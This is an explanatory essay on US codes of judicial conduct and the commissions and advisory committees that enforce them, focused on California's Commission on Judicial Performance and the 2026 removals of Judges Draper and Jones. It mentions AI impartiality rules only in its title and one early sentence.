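# Judicial conduct commissions and ethics advisory opinions, and what they suggest for enforcing impartiality rules on AI systems

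## Codes of judicial conduct and the bodies that interpret and enforce them

A code of judicial conduct is a set of written rules on how judges must behave, on the bench and in private life. In the United States, each state adopts its own code, and federal judges have a separate one. The state codes closely resemble each other because they are based on the Model Code of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of lawyers. The ABA issued the model in 1972 and revised it in 1990 and 2007, according to the guide *Ethical Standards for Judges*.

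Two kinds of body interpret and enforce codes of judicial conduct. A conduct commission receives complaints about judges, investigates them, and either disciplines the judge or recommends that a court do so. An advisory committee tells judges who ask, usually before they act, what the code requires of them. Governments and companies have recently begun to write impartiality rules for AI assistants, and they also have to decide who interprets the rules and who enforces them.

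After focus groups in 2023, a vice president of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) said that "almost nobody knows that codes of judicial conduct exist" (NCSC, *Judicial conduct commission data now available using interactive tool*, 2025).

### What the codes require

Under Rule 2.2 of the Model Code, a judge must "perform all duties of judicial office fairly and impartially". The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 5-302.2. Impartiality and fairness* uses the same words. Rule 1.2 also requires judges to avoid impropriety and the appearance of impropriety. Conduct creates that appearance if it would give reasonable people the impression that the judge has broken the code or is unfit for the work.

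So a judge can breach the code even if she is fair. The NCSC gives the example of a judge whose nephew is a lawyer in the case. She may well be able to decide it without favour, but she must still step aside, because the parties should not have to trust that she is fair. The test also avoids an inquiry into the judge's mind, which nobody could carry out reliably.

Rule 2.11 applies the same idea to individual cases. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct* (2017) requires judges to disqualify themselves wherever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". It then gives an open-ended list of such circumstances, including personal bias, personal knowledge of disputed facts, and a close relative who is a party. The list does not include friendship, so whether a judge must withdraw from a friend's case depends entirely on the general phrase.

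A judge's duty to withdraw from a case holds even if no party asks, according to the American Bar Association's *Comment on Rule 2.11*. Judges should also disclose facts that the parties might think relevant, even if the judge considers them harmless. The rule of necessity is the one exception to the duty to withdraw. If a lawsuit concerns the salaries of all judges, for example, some judge with an interest in the outcome has to hear it.

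Much of this is vague. The drafters concede in their comment to Rule 1.2, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch reproduces, that the rule has to be general because nobody could list all the conduct that undermines confidence in a judge. Someone therefore has to decide how it applies in each case.

### A friend's case, four ways

Four things can happen when a judge's impartiality is in doubt, and complainants often confuse them. A court can correct the ruling, usually on appeal. The judge can leave the case, which lawyers call disqualification or recusal. A commission or court can discipline the judge. The judge can also avoid the problem by consulting an advisory committee beforehand.

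A Louisiana divorce case went through three of the four. According to the state supreme court's opinion, *In re Badeaux* (Clark, 2011), Judge Reginald Badeaux was randomly assigned the divorce and custody case in 2006, although he was a close friend of both spouses. He kept the case for sixteen months and continued to socialise with the husband. On a trip to Florida, the two men discussed where the couple's son should go to school.

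In August 2007 the husband came to the courthouse with a custody order he had drafted. A clerk led him out to the judge's car, where the judge signed it without notice to the mother. The order had no supporting affidavit and no provision for her to visit the boy. The judge admitted knowing that the papers did not satisfy the statute, and said his pen was not working well enough to strike out the bad parts.

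The order itself was corrected first. The mother asked for a new trial, and in September another judge of the same court set the order aside because it did not comply with the code of civil procedure. The mother got her remedy, and nothing happened to Badeaux. In most cases a higher court reviews the ruling on appeal, but it too decides whether the ruling was lawful.

He had recused himself about a week earlier, after she accused him of bias. Recusal is not a penalty, because it removes a judge from only one case and does not require a finding that the judge was actually biased.

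Discipline took much longer. The mother complained in September 2007, Louisiana's Judiciary Commission filed a formal charge in June 2010, and in 2011 the supreme court publicly censured Badeaux and ordered him to pay $1,439.15 in costs. He stayed in office, and the discipline could not affect the custody case. Although the commission believed his apology, it wanted a public sanction so that citizens and other judges would know that such conduct is unacceptable.

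A 2019 ABA ethics opinion sorts a judge's relationships into acquaintances, friendships and close personal relationships. Acquaintance alone does not require disqualification and usually does not require disclosure (Minnesota Lawyer, 2020). Penton (2019) reported in *When Are Judges And Attorneys Too Close For Comfort?* that friendship does not necessarily disqualify a judge either; the strictest duties apply to close personal relationships.

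New York's advisory committee uses a similar scale, and the New York State Courts' *Opinion 26-30* (2026) is a good example of how such advice works. A judge had a "close social relationship" with a lawyer for about two years. They drifted apart without quarrelling and now exchange birthday messages. The question was whether the old classification still bound the judge.

The committee set out the rules and reviewed its earlier opinions, including one about a judge who no longer spoke to a childhood friend. It answered that the judge may go by the current relationship. It listed factors to weigh, such as how often the judge and the lawyer meet, whether their families have financial or political ties, and whether they share confidences. It left the judge, who knows the facts, to decide whether to hear the lawyer's cases.

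Advice of this kind helps only judges who recognize that they face an ethical question. Badeaux told the commission he had thought his friendship gave him "a unique opportunity" to help the couple, and a judge who thinks that way is unlikely to ask a committee for advice. Judges who do receive an opinion may not follow it. *NY Judge's Fundraising Conflicts Spur Censure And Retirement* (Runyeon, 2025) reports that New York's conduct commission censured Justice Muller in April 2025 for failing to step aside from cases in which his own campaign officials and fundraisers appeared as lawyers. An advisory opinion had required him to disclose those ties, according to the website Abusive Discretion, but he told the parties only after Election Day.

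*In re the Honorable Ryan D. Johanningsmeier*, decided by Indiana's supreme court in 2018, suggests that appeal and recusal do not catch enough of this to make discipline unnecessary. The judge had taken over a close friend's speeding case and restored the friend's driving licence the same day, without hearing the prosecutor. The state's commission sent him a private letter of caution, but he kept the case for another year. He then remarked at a hearing that he had hoped the State would dismiss it. The prosecutor promptly asked for a dismissal, and he granted it.

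Neither side had reason to appeal, because the judge's friend had won and the prosecutor had requested the result. Recusal was up to the judge, and he refused. Discipline was the only remedy left, and the court publicly reprimanded him.

### Removing judges before 1960

For most of American history, states had no judicial conduct commissions and could remove a judge only through the legislature or the voters. Braithwaite's *Removal and Retirement of Judges in Missouri* describes the three traditional procedures as they stood in 1968. Forty-six states had impeachment, in which the lower house of the legislature brings charges and the upper house tries them. Twenty-eight had legislative address, a formal request by both houses that the governor remove the judge. Seven had recall, in which enough signatures on a petition force a special election.

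States rarely used their formal procedures for removing judges. Of the forty states that answered an ABA survey in 1960, only seventeen had ever impeached a judge, with a total of fifty-two trials and nineteen removals, according to Goldman (1980), *Judicial Disciplinary Commissions*, a study for the US Justice Department. In North Carolina, impeachment had not removed a judge since 1868, and the legislature had never used its other procedure, a joint resolution against a disabled judge. A state commission on the courts concluded in 1971 that the resolution procedure "lacks even a deterrent effect", according to the UNC School of Government's *The North Carolina Judicial Standards Commission*.

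Impeachment was rare partly because it could end only in removal or in nothing. Legislators had no proportionate response to a judge who was lazy or rude, and they had little appetite for a long trial over a small offence. Impeachment was also poorly suited to judges who were ill. Wheeler and Levin (1979), in *Judicial Discipline and Removal in the United States*, describe John Pickering, an early federal judge whom Congress removed by impeachment although he was plainly insane and had committed no high crime. The process was partisan too. Goldman notes that all five federal judges whom the House had impeached since 1803 faced consistent opposition from the other party.

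Colleagues instead dealt with difficult judges informally. One federal chief judge told a Senate hearing that he had assigned such a judge to a town precisely because court was never held there. Wheeler and Levin thought such private methods were pervasive. The public could not see these methods, and a judge subjected to them had no hearing.

### The spread of commissions

In November 1960, California's voters created the first permanent body to deal with judicial misconduct. It had nine members (five judges, two lawyers and two other citizens), according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's own *Mandate & Legislative History*. It investigated complaints and could recommend that the state supreme court remove a judge. Voters later added milder measures, public censure in 1966 and private admonishment in 1976.

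In its early years, California's commission worked mostly through resignations and retirements rather than formal removals. Braithwaite counted forty-four judges who resigned or retired during an investigation in the commission's first seven years, while the first formal removal came only in 1973. Wheeler and Levin found it plausible that fear of removal explained many of these departures, though some of the judges would surely have left anyway. The commission reported that disabling illness and the mental decline of old age were the most common difficulties among the ten who left in 1963, but illness was the kind of case that impeachment had handled worst.

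Other states copied the idea quickly. Wheeler and Levin count six that acted between 1960 and 1966, twenty-one between 1967 and 1972, and another twenty-one jurisdictions by 1979. By 1981 all fifty states and the District of Columbia had a procedure, according to *Those Who Judge the Judges* (1983). In 1980 Congress passed a statute under which federal judges discipline one another.

*State Judicial Conduct Organizations* (Shaman, 1988) divides state judicial conduct commissions into two designs. In forty-one states and the District of Columbia, a single panel investigated, held the hearing and then usually recommended a sanction to the state's highest court. Most of these panels relied on that court's final review to guard against their own bias. The other nine states gave the investigation to one body and the judgment to another, so that nobody would judge a case they had prosecuted. This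 separation duplicated work and caused delay.

The commissions' authority now extends to state supreme court justices. *Judicial Misconduct Procedures in All Fifty States and the District of Columbia* (2024), from the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, found that all fifty states have procedures that cover them. The NCSC counts forty-four states, plus the District of Columbia, where disciplinary proceedings can lead to removal, and forty jurisdictions where they can lead to suspension without pay.

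### Accountability and independence

A body with the power to end judges' careers can also intimidate them. Wheeler and Levin describe "two polar needs," preserving judges' independence and dealing with judges who cannot or will not do the job properly. Independence mattered when federal trial judges ordered the desegregation of Southern schools despite strident and sometimes violent local opposition. Many observers credit the judges' secure tenure with making this possible, and a disciplinary body that answered to local opinion could have stopped them.

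Judicial conduct bodies usually discipline behaviour and leave rulings to the appeal courts. Good-faith errors of fact or law do not violate the duty of impartiality, according to the American Bar Association's *Comment on Rule 2.2*. North Carolina's commission may review only conduct, not matters of law. The law professor Charles Geyh explained why in a 2013 article: reversing judges for honest mistakes is healthy, but "to punish judges for honest mistakes threatens their decisional independence". Maine's drafters included this passage in their *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. Introductory Note*.

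That protection covers only honest errors. Geyh allows discipline where errors are so gross or frequent that they reveal bad faith or incompetence, which makes the boundary between error and misconduct hard to enforce. Badeaux's custody order was a legal error, and another judge corrected it as one. It was also part of the misconduct case against him, because he knew the order was defective and signed it for a friend. If a tired judge who had never met the parties had signed the same order, it would probably have been a matter for appeal alone.

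It is hard to establish whether commissions actually make judges timid. Goldman sent questionnaires to 743 judges in North Carolina, New York and Massachusetts, asking how the commission affected six of their functions. For each function, between 85 and 95 percent of respondents reported no effect or a good one. However, only 222 judges replied, and a judge who has become more cautious may not notice the change or may not want to tell a researcher working for the Justice Department. The respondents were divided over whether the commissions did much to punish misconduct or reinforce the rules.

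## California's Commission on Judicial Performance: members, powers and procedure

California's Commission on Judicial Performance can remove a judge from office without approval from the legislature or a court. It has eleven members, six of whom are neither judges nor lawyers.

### Who sits on the commission

California's Commission on Judicial Performance has eleven members, six of them members of the public, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The governor, the state senate's Rules Committee and the speaker of the state assembly each appoint two of the public members. The state supreme court appoints three judges, one from the court of appeal and two from the trial courts, and the governor appoints two lawyers. Members are unpaid, serve four-year terms for at most ten years in total, and meet about seven times a year. At the end of 2025 the public members included a festival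 organiser, a professor of Chicana and Chicano studies and the human resources director of a college district.

The commission oversees 1,868 judgeships. According to its *Organization & Budget*, it has 29 authorised staff positions, 17 of them for lawyers, and a budget of $7.2 million for 2025–26.

Judges held five of the commission's original nine seats but lost their majority in 1994 through a ballot measure, Proposition 190. The Los Angeles Times' *Overhaul of Judges' Discipline Panel* (1994) summarized the case for it. Complaints rose from 260 in 1980 to 950 in 1993, while cases ending in discipline rose only from nine to sixteen. Until that September, the commission had gone six years without voting to publicly censure or remove a judge. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky argued that judges acting in secret at least appeared to protect other judges.

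The California Judges Association proposed a panel of twelve instead, with four judges, four lawyers and four members of the public. Opponents of Proposition 190 warned that politicians would appoint eight of the commission's eleven members, who could gang up on the three judges. Almost 64 percent of voters approved it, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 190, Disciplinary Proceedings and Removal of State Judges Amendment (1994)*. The measure opened hearings on formal charges to the public and gave the commission the supreme court's power to censure and remove judges.

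### From complaint to decision

Anyone can complain in writing, even anonymously, and the commission can also act on a news report. Staff lawyers first research the legal issues and may ask the complainant for more information, but they may not contact the judge or the court. The commissioners then review each complaint and order an investigation only if the alleged facts would be misconduct "if true and not otherwise explained". The commission closes most complaints at this stage, and the judge may never learn of them.

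The next stage is the preliminary investigation, in which staff lawyers interview witnesses, read court records and sometimes watch the judge at work. If the evidence shows that the complaint has no merit, the commission can close it without contacting the judge. Otherwise it writes to the judge, who has 20 days to respond. The commission also used to open "staff inquiries", with 85 in 2016 and six in 2022, but its annual tables have marked that category as not applicable since 2023.

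The judge may have a lawyer at this and every later stage. The state spent $2 million in 2024–25 on insurance that covers judges' defence, according to the Daily Journal's *After years of criticism, California's judicial discipline agency shows signs*. But the judge has no right yet to see the investigators' evidence. Some judges and their lawyers asked for that right when the legislature set up the Committee to Review the Operations and Structure of the Commission on Judicial Performance. The committee's *Report and Recommendations* (2023) rejected the idea because early disclosure could expose witnesses and let judges interfere with the inquiry.

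The commission can pause an investigation, usually because the lawsuit behind the complaint is still before the judge and the commission does not want to affect the outcome. It can also monitor a judge for up to two years, or offer mentoring by another judge, if the judge could correct the problem, such as rudeness in court.

If the investigation supports one of the lesser penalties, from an advisory letter to a public admonishment, the commission notifies the judge of the penalty it intends to impose. The judge has 30 days to respond. If the judge accepts the penalty, it becomes final. A judge who objects can contest it in person before the commission, but must give up any right to a full hearing and to supreme court review. In return, the commission can only confirm, reduce or drop the penalty. A judge who faces an admonishment can instead demand formal proceedings.

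The commission can also begin formal proceedings if the allegations are serious, but it rarely does; it started two in 2025. The case becomes public when formal proceedings begin. The judge receives the charges and the evidence together and has 20 days to answer. If there is substantial evidence that the judge poses a threat of serious harm to the public or to the courts, the commission can bar the judge from working while the case is pending.

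The commission may hear the evidence itself, but it had never done so when the California State Auditor (2019) examined its work. Instead, it asks the supreme court to appoint three special masters, who are active or retired judges with training in disciplinary cases. A lawyer for the commission, called the examiner, presents the case against the judge, and the state's ordinary rules of evidence apply. The masters then report their findings on the facts and on whether the judge broke the code, but they do not recommend a penalty.

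The examiner must prove the charges by clear and convincing evidence. The Committee to Review the Operations and Structure of the Commission on Judicial Performance described this as proof that a charge is "highly and substantially more likely than not to be true". Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Six states, including New York and Texas, use the ordinary civil standard to discipline judges. Committee members who favored that standard argued that it would catch more misconduct, and that judges, who owe the public the highest standards of conduct, should not be harder to discipline. The committee rejected their position by nine votes to five.

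Both sides can object to the masters' report and argue before the commissioners, who then vote. The commission usually accepts the masters' account of the facts, because the masters saw the witnesses testify. It is more willing to disagree with them about how serious the misconduct was. The decision records how each member voted.

The judge can then petition the state supreme court, which may decline the case or examine the whole record afresh. To challenge an advisory letter, a judge instead asks the court to order the commission to act lawfully. Judge Nancy Ayers of Ventura County challenged a letter that criticized her for bringing a guide dog in training to her courtroom. The commission withdrew the letter after the supreme court became involved, according to The Recorder's *Lawmakers Want Audit of Judicial Discipline Commission* (2016).

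A time limit also protects judges. The commission can censure or remove a judge only for conduct that occurred no more than six years before the judge's current term began, and it must finish the case before that term ends. The review committee learned of serious cases that the commission had dropped because time ran out. The committee recommended a uniform limit of fifteen years, with no limit for felonies or conduct involving moral turpitude.

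### One body or two

The same eleven commission members decide whether to investigate a judge, whether to bring charges and what penalty to impose. Judges often argue that this violates due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

The usual answer comes from *Withrow v. Larkin*, a 1975 case. A state medical board investigated Dr Larkin, then notified him that it would hold a hearing on his alleged misconduct and decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal district court blocked the hearing because the board was acting as both prosecutor and judge, according to Quimbee's *Withrow v. Larkin*. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that combining the two roles "does not, without more," create an unconstitutional risk of bias.

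The words "without more" allow a challenge based on the facts of a particular case, but such a challenge is hard to win. The challenger must overcome a presumption that the decision-makers are honest, as a dissenting judge in *Rogers v. Texas Optometry Board* summarized the ruling.

*Bifurcated judicial discipline systems*, by Gray, lists decisions from twenty-two states and reports that every state supreme court that has considered the objection from judges has rejected it. The courts' main reason was that a state supreme court can correct any unfairness on review, according to *Investigation of California Commission on Judicial Performance Both Hits and Misses*, from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. That reason has become weaker in California. The California State Auditor pointed out that the state's supreme court approved the single body in 1989 partly because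 the court itself made the final decision. Proposition 190 took that role away, and the court now chooses which cases to review.

Having the same commissioners investigate and hear a case can be constitutional and still look unfair to the judges accused. Before the American Bar Association published model disciplinary rules in 1994, its drafting committee studied commissions in twelve states. One of the most consistent complaints from judges and their lawyers was that commissioners who have read the whole investigation file and approved the charges can hardly be neutral about them. The model rules therefore assign the investigation and the hearing to different members.

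Many states then separated the functions. Shaman counted nine such states in 1988. Gray counts twenty, plus three that separate the functions only in some circumstances. Nine of the twenty did so by dividing one commission into panels, all between 1995 and 2008.

The table compares California's commission with three other designs. Its details on appointments outside California come mainly from *Composition of judicial conduct commissions* (2019), a state-by-state list.

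| State | Judges, lawyers, lay members | Who appoints them | Who brings charges | Who hears the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3, 2, 6 | Supreme court (judges); governor (lawyers); governor and legislative leaders (lay) | The commission | Special masters, then the commission |
| Alabama | 4, 2, 3 on each of two bodies | Mainly supreme court and judges' associations (judges); state bar (lawyers); governor (lay) | Judicial Inquiry Commission | Court of the Judiciary |
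| Arizona | 6, 2, 3 | Supreme court (judges); state bar (lawyers); governor (lay) | A panel of three members | The other eight members, or a hearing officer |
| Washington | 3, 2, 6 | Judges of each court level (judges); state bar (lawyers); governor (lay) | The commission | The commission |

Alabama separates investigation from adjudication most completely. The Judicial Inquiry Commission investigates and may file a complaint only if it has a reasonable basis. The Court of the Judiciary, which has different members, then holds a public hearing and sets the penalty. If the judge appeals, the state supreme court reviews whether the evidence proves misconduct, and it leaves the penalty unchanged if it does.

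In Arizona, a single commission brings charges and hears cases, but it assigns the two jobs to different members. For each case, the chair picks three members, if possible a judge, a lawyer and a lay member, to decide whether to investigate fully and bring charges. These three do not take part in the hearing. The separation is weaker than Alabama's, because the members who hear the case work alongside the three who brought it and may swap roles with them in the next case.

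Like California, Washington has a single body with six lay members out of eleven. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 2.64.020*, the governor appoints all six and so chooses a majority, while California's governor chooses only four of the eleven members. The Utah Code limits the governor's influence differently, by allowing no more than two of the governor's public appointees to belong to the governor's party.

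In 2019 the California State Auditor recommended splitting the commission's work between two bodies, one to investigate and one to decide discipline. She gave the example of a judge accused of bias, sexual harassment and rudeness. If the investigation proves only the rudeness, the commissioners who choose the penalty still know about the other two accusations. She compared this to a jury made up of the detectives who investigated the case. Her staff reviewed thirty cases that ended in admonishments and found none in which the commission had cited an unproven allegation as a reason. But the commission does not record its deliberations, so the review could not rule out that unproven allegations had influenced its decisions.

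IAALS thought the comparison with detectives was wrong. Judges who try cases without a jury also hear about evidence they then have to ignore, and the legal system trusts them to do so. At a meeting IAALS held in 2018, several participants argued that separate bodies cost more and make accused judges wait longer. IAALS concluded that checks inside a single commission could be enough.

California has some checks of this kind. The lawyer who advises the commissioners on contested cases takes no part in investigating or prosecuting them, and the special masters come from outside the commission. These checks do not resolve the auditor's main objection, because the commissioners still see the unproven allegations.

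The 2023 review committee recommended keeping the single body. It cited the cost and delay of a second one and said that nobody had shown actual harm from the existing design. By law, four of the committee's fifteen seats went to the commission's director, its chair, its legal advisor and a current or former member, so the review was not an outside one.

### What judges, lawyers and lay members bring

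The review committee defended the use of judges as special masters by citing their expertise. Judges know how a trial should run and how much pressure a judge works under. Special masters also rule on evidence during the hearing, and an untrained person's mistakes could give the accused judge grounds to challenge the result.

A common fear is that judges go easy on their colleagues, and the California State Auditor found some support for this in the five cases that completed formal proceedings between mid-2013 and mid-2018. One case was unusual in having 32 instances of misconduct, and the commission agreed with the masters on 31 of them. The other four cases had 18 instances in total. The commission agreed with the masters on nine of these and judged the other nine to be more serious than the masters had.

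One of the five judges had ordered the release of an arrested man he knew personally. The masters found too little evidence that he had acted in bad faith. The commissioners read the transcript and found this finding hard to accept, but they deferred to the masters. They censured the judge and said his good faith had influenced the penalty.

The auditor concluded that the masters tended to be lenient toward their peers. But the figures would also fit a commission that was too harsh because it had approved the charges itself. One of the five judges argued that the commission habitually ruled more harshly than the masters, though the supreme court declined to review his case. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

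Lawyers see many judges at work and can recognize abnormal behaviour. But they may later argue a case before a judge they have disciplined, or before that judge's colleagues. This is a practical concern in California, where both lawyer members belong to law firms and one tries cases. Alabama, Arizona and Washington let the state bar choose the lawyers, which prevents the governor from choosing them but gives the legal profession that power.

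Lay members have no professional loyalty to judges, and they can see a courtroom as most litigants do. Critics worry that they lack legal training or will favour the politicians who appointed them. California's procedure partly makes up for the lack of training, because the masters rule on the evidence before the lay members vote. It offers less protection against favouritism, though three political authorities share the appointments.

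Abel's *Testing Three Commonsense Intuitions About Judicial Conduct Commissions* used ten years of data from thirty-five states and found no statistical support for the idea that commissions controlled by lay members discipline more judges than those controlled by judges and lawyers. A commission's budget did correlate strongly with the number of disciplinary actions. This could be because money pays for investigators, but legislatures may also give more to commissions that have more misconduct to deal with.

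California's record does not show a clear effect of the lay majority either. About 1.7 percent of complaints led to discipline in 1993, when judges had the majority, and 1.9 percent did in 2025. Severe public penalties did become more common. After the six years without a vote for public censure or removal, the commission removed thirteen judges and publicly censured forty-three between 1995 and 2022. But Proposition 190 also changed the commission's powers and opened its hearings to the public, so the new majority may not be the cause.

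The commission's budget does not explain its recent discipline figures well. The budget grew from $4.3 million to about $7.2 million in a decade, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Daily Journal. Over roughly the same period, cases ending in discipline fell from 45 in 2016 to 34 in 2025, though public penalties rose from eight to thirteen.

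## Sanctions from private letter to removal: the case of Judge Robert Draper

When California's Commission on Judicial Performance began work in 1961, removal was the only penalty, and only the state supreme court could impose it. The commission considered 68 matters that year, according to its *2011 Annual Report* (2016). It now has five penalties and imposes all of them itself. In November 2026 it imposed the heaviest, removal, on Robert Draper, an 84-year-old trial judge in Los Angeles.

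### The five penalties

The mildest penalty is an advisory letter, in which the commission tells a judge that some conduct was improper and cautions against repeating it. The public never sees the letter, and the person who complained learns only that the commission took corrective action. The judge keeps the job and the salary, so the letter matters mainly in later decisions. The commission can count it against the judge in a new case, and under the state constitution a governor considering the judge for another judicial post can ask to read it.

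A private admonishment is just as confidential, but the commission uses it for more serious behaviour. The commission's annual reports summarize such cases without naming the judges.

In a public admonishment, the commission names the judge and posts its reasons online. In December 2025 the Commission on Judicial Performance (2025) publicly admonished a former court commissioner named Driessen, who had done some of the work of a judge. He had told a litigant that he was an "authority higher than God", denied fee waivers out of contempt for the people who receive them, and cut up drivers' licences in open court. A sitting judge who receives a public admonishment keeps their pay and office. It harms the judge's reputation and perhaps their chances at the next election, since California's trial judges serve six-year terms.

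A public censure condemns the judge more severely, but a censured judge also stays in office. If the judge has already left, the commission can add a bar on ever working in the state's courts as a judge again. The commission describes this as the most severe discipline available against a retired judge (quoted in johnchiv, 2025). It imposed the bar on former Justice Murray, who had failed to write prompt opinions in 132 appeals.

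Removal ends the judge's term early. Under the state constitution, a removed judge also cannot hold judicial office or take temporary assignments in California's courts, and is suspended from practising law until the supreme court decides otherwise. California has no penalty between censure and removal for a sitting judge. Some other states suspend judges without pay for a few months as punishment for misconduct. California does not, though it does suspend them without pay after a criminal conviction.

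The kind of misconduct limits the penalty. Wilful misconduct is improper behaviour committed in bad faith by a judge acting in an official role. Prejudicial misconduct does not require bad faith, only behaviour that would lower a reasonable observer's respect for the courts. The commission can censure or remove a judge for either. A breach of the code that meets neither definition is "improper action", for which the heaviest penalty is a public admonishment. One case can include all three. In *Inquiry Concerning Hyde*, the Commission on Judicial Performance removed Judge Ronald Hyde of Alameda County in 2003 after finding two acts of wilful misconduct, four of prejudicial misconduct and one improper action.

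### The charges against Draper

In February 2023, Draper held a post-trial hearing in a sexual harassment lawsuit. *Judge removed for engaging in 'extensive and severe misconduct'* (Robert, 2026) reports that Draper lectured a Black lawyer about Black football players and race relations in the South. In his chambers, he told women lawyers in the case about men at his old law firm who had slept with their secretaries. He also stroked a woman lawyer's hair, according to *涉性騷擾及種族歧視 洛縣84歲法官被革職* (星島日報, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Los Angeles Times's reporting.

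An appeals court reversed the plaintiff's $10 million verdict because of Draper's comments, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge's 'extreme and bizarre' comments lead to ethics investigation*. The reversal hurt the plaintiff, who now faced a second trial, but did not punish Draper. Newman (2026), in *Judicial Misconduct*, treats behaviour that deprives litigants of a fair trial separately from misconduct, but Draper's remarks were both. His court then gave him duties away from the public, as the Daily Journal's *LA judge criticized by panel assigned to non-public courtroom* (2025) reported that June.

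By then, two senior judges of Draper's court had written to the commission, in 2022 and 2023, accusing him of sending colleagues racist and abusive emails. Samantha Jessner, the presiding judge at the time, thought his declining health had left him unable to do the job, and Eric Taylor thought his grip on reality had visibly weakened.

On 14 January 2026 the commission filed formal charges against Draper in seven counts. It accused him of bias and of improper contacts with colleagues and people involved in cases, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Draper discipline case set for October argument* (2026). It also accused him of revealing confidential juvenile records and not cooperating with its inquiry.

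The commission also initially alleged that Draper had a disability that interfered with his duties, but it withdrew this claim, the Los Angeles broadcaster LAist reported. The commission can retire a disabled judge, and the law then treats the retirement as voluntary. Without the disability claim, the commission could no longer end his career without blaming him for his behaviour.

Draper told the Los Angeles Times that he had committed no misconduct. He described the case as revenge for his opposition to another judge's campaign to become presiding judge, and compared the commission to the Russian mafia. Speaking to LAist, he denied only some of the allegations and gave reasons for others. Robert reports that Draper also called the charges "contrary to all credible evidence and/or taken wholly out of context".

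Three special masters, the judges who find the facts in such cases, heard six days of evidence in May. Janice Brown, a lawyer, testified about the remarks Draper had made to women in his chambers. During his own testimony, Draper commented on how dark two Black people's skin was, and the commission later cited these comments. In June he lost his bid for re-election.

### Why the commission chose removal

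The commission scheduled oral argument for 7 October, with two of its eleven members recused (Commission on Judicial Performance, 2026). On 10 November it upheld seventeen findings of misconduct and ordered Draper's removal.

The Commission on Judicial Performance's *Public Decisions Database* summarizes the commission's reasons. Draper made offensive comments about race, and his other comments and actions reflected gender bias. He started improper ex parte communications, contacts about a case with one side in the absence of the other. He also failed to cooperate with the investigation. The commission considered all this worse because he showed no insight or remorse and his testimony at the hearing lacked candour.

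Draper's main mitigating circumstance was his record. Hernández (2026), in *Embroiled LA County judge is removed from the bench for ‘severe misconduct’*, describes an "unblemished 14-year tenure" before the case. The same argument had failed in 2020, when the commission removed Justice Johnson of the Court of Appeal over unwanted touching and sexual comments. Johnson's lawyer called it unprecedented to remove a sitting judge who had never been disciplined and whose legal work nobody disputed, according to the broadcaster KSL. California judges therefore have no right to a milder penalty before removal.

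The commission's reasons for removing Draper also explain why a censure would not have been enough. It concluded that he either seriously lacked awareness of the ethical rules or was unwilling to follow them. It had said much the same of Judge Tony Mallery, citing "a troubling inability to conform his behavior" or a failure to understand what being a judge requires (Commission on Judicial Performance, 2024). A censured judge goes back to work, so a censure protects later litigants only if the judge changes. The commission had little reason to expect that of Draper, who had made new racial remarks while defending himself over earlier ones.

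Dishonesty also weighs heavily in California. The Commission on Judicial Performance's *Inquiry Concerning Saucedo* (2015) places honesty and integrity "foremost" among the factors and says that few acts justify removal better than deliberately giving the commission false information. But a judge who sincerely believes the charges are wrong will deny them, and a commission that disagrees may treat the denial as a lack of insight. False testimony is a better reason for a heavier penalty than a failure to show remorse, because a judge can contest the charges without lying. The commission relied on both against Draper.

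The removal order takes effect after thirty days, in the second week of December, less than a month before Draper's term would have ended in early January. Its lasting effects are the ban on judicial work, including temporary assignments, and the suspension of his right to practise law. If the commission had waited until he left office, it could still have used a censure to bar him from judicial work, but it could not have suspended him as a lawyer.

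Draper called the decision wrong and planned to ask the state supreme court to review it. As of 25 November, the commission's database listed no petition.

### New York's removal of Walter Jones

Two weeks before the Draper decision, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, removed Walter Jones, a Canandaigua town justice since 1999. The case was based on two encounters about five days apart in May 2024, according to *Canandaigua town justice removed after racial slur and biased comments* (2026), a local news report.

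In the first, outside the county jail, Jones used the n-word at least three times while talking to a court employee and an assistant public defender. He said he was quoting his father in a story about tolerance, and that a euphemism would have spoiled the story's meaning.

The second encounter was in court. A Black woman with visible facial injuries told Jones she needed to return to the hospital. He refused to release her without bail, and she accused him of racism. After she left, he said from the bench, "Naturally she played the race card." He then told her lawyer that she would probably have attacked the lawyer if she had not been in handcuffs.

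Jones's defence has some force on the first charge, because a person can repeat a slur without endorsing it. But the referee who heard the evidence did not believe his claims that he had used the word only once, that he had warned his listeners, and that he would have told the story the same way to a Black person. His explanation for the "race card" remark, that he felt bad for the woman, also did not persuade the commission.

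The Court of Appeals found at least an appearance of racial bias, so it did not have to determine what Jones privately thought of Black people. Jones objected that this was strict liability, or liability regardless of intent, and that people disagree about whether such remarks are improper. The court answered that judges must meet a higher standard than the general public.

In New York, the conduct commission investigates and recommends removal, but the Court of Appeals has final authority. It reviews the record itself and can impose a milder or harsher penalty than the commission chose. In California, the commission's own order removes the judge unless the state supreme court agrees to take the case and overturns the order. Jones was therefore entitled to a court's judgment on his penalty, but the California court can decline to review Draper's.

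New York reserves removal for extreme cases. Under the New York Courts' *Matter of Simon (State Commn. on Jud. Conduct)*, a judge can be removed for a pattern of unacceptable behaviour or for an abuse of power that "irredeemably damaged public confidence" in the court. Although two episodes in one week barely form a pattern, the ABA Journal's *Judge is removed for alleged sexist and belittling comments, undisclosed income* reports that the Court of Appeals had already removed a judge named Miller for a small number of incidents, reasoning that the nature of the wrongdoing matters as well as its frequency.

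### Comparing the two cases

Many courts use a list of factors to choose penalties. Washington's supreme court set out ten in *In re Deming* (1987). The table applies nine of them to Draper and Jones, combining related factors.

| Factors from *In re Deming* | Draper | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated act or pattern; nature and frequency | Seventeen findings, including racial and sexual remarks and ex parte communications | Two encounters in one week, with a slur and remarks about a defendant |
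| In or out of the courtroom; official or private capacity | At a hearing, in chambers and with colleagues | Outside the jail after court, and from the bench |
| Whether the judge admits the acts and tries to change | Denied misconduct and made further racial remarks while testifying | Admitted using the slur but denied that it could suggest bias |
| Length of service | About 15 years | 27 years |
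| Earlier complaints | Letters from two senior judges | Earlier warnings |
| Effect on respect for the courts | An appeals court reversed a verdict | The court found at least an appearance of racial bias |

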